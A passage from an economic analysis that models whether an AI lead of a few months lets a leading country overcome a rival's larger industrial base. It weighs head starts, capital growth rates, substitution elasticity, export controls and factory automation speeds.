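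If both countries follow the same path and the leader starts earlier, their growth rates are equal but the leader still gains. In Binder's example, a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year gives the leader four times the production. An eight-month head start gives a much smaller advantage, multiplying the leader's relative capital by 1.5 at a growth rate of 0.59 and by 1.9 at 0.95.

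An eight-month lead adds even less during the transition. If the economy takes four years to double, its average growth rate is 0.17 a year, so eight months' growth amounts to 12 percent. With this and the 5 to 17 percent advantage in B, a fourfold lead in cognition offsets a gap of 2 at a σ of between 0.61 and 0.65, instead of 0.70. Several small advantages together could therefore matter more than a much larger lead in cognition alone.

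The AI lag is usually measured by how long ago the leader was as good as the rival is now. The relevant head start may be longer, because it depends on how long the rival will take to reach the leader's present level. For Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which scaling01 estimated to be the strongest American model at the time, the analysis projected that catching up would take about 9 to 11 months. An 11-month head start would multiply the leader's relative capital by 1.7 at a growth rate of 0.59 a year, and by 2.4 at 0.95.

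### When the larger base wins

The rival wins if it soon has plenty of its own AI, even if not the best, and σ stays below about 0.6. To have that much AI, it needs enough chips to run AI throughout industry, so export controls might matter more by keeping c low than by delaying the best Chinese model.

The rival also has to automate soon after the leader does, and its existing industries could help. In Binder's model, the American transition is slow because machinery and metals are a small part of the economy. Raising their share from 1.1 to 17 percent takes about four doublings of machinery relative to everything else. A country that starts with twice the share needs only three. Each early doubling takes months, so starting with the larger share could save about as much time as the rival loses by being behind in AI. Binder did not model China, so this is an inference from the American results.

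Politics could also help the rival. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states have a structural advantage in expanding industry. A state that can hold down consumption and direct investment to machinery could grow faster than one that leaves those decisions to households and firms. But in Binder's model, saving more than about 70 percent of output no longer speeds up growth, because the factories that make capital goods can't expand any faster.

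### When the better AI wins

The leader's first opportunity comes early, while the rival uses little AI. With c = 1, α = 0.4 and σ at 0.4 or less, a fourfold lead offsets any capital gap. Once the rival has three times its base-year cognition, the same lead offsets a gap of only 1.2 at σ = 0.4. To benefit, the leader would have to deploy its AI in factories within months, and earlier technologies have spread through industry much more slowly.

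Faster AI progress helps the leader only to a limited extent, because the rival's cognition also grows faster. If cognition doubles every two months, an eight-month lead gives the leader sixteen times the rival's cognition, but the rival goes from 10 to 100 times its base-year cognition in less than seven months. Once the rival reaches 100 times, with σ at 0.7, the leader's sixteenfold advantage offsets only a 1.4-fold gap in physical capital.

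The leader's better chance is to build machines faster. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, an engineer's essay on growth, argues that making machines takes a great deal of skilled work. An MRI scanner is expensive largely because specialists make its magnet, and the equipment for making that magnet, in small numbers. Cheaper cognitive work would therefore make capital cheaper too. But the leader's capital stock would have to grow far faster than past experience suggests. The essay puts the peak growth of South Korea's capital stock at about 13 percent a year. At that rate, a country would need more than five years to double its capital relative to a rival whose capital did not grow at all.

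The third part of Binder's series gives reasons to expect growth of 1 to 2 a year, a doubling every four to eight months, without any new technology. Automated factories need no offices, and there is little reason to build machines that last 30 years in a fast-growing economy. Cheap robot labour would also make older methods worthwhile again. For example, a steel mill of 1947 employed many more people than a modern one but used less capital per ton. This is evidence that sufficiently cheap labour can replace capital, although the leader would still have to build the robots and the mills.

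If both countries reached such rates with the leader eight months ahead, the leader's capital relative to the other country's would rise by a factor of 1.9 to 3.8. That lead would close a twofold gap if capital grew at a rate of 1.04 a year, just above the bottom of Binder's range. In steel, where the gap is more than tenfold, the rate would have to exceed 3.5 a year, which means capital would double in less than two and a half months.
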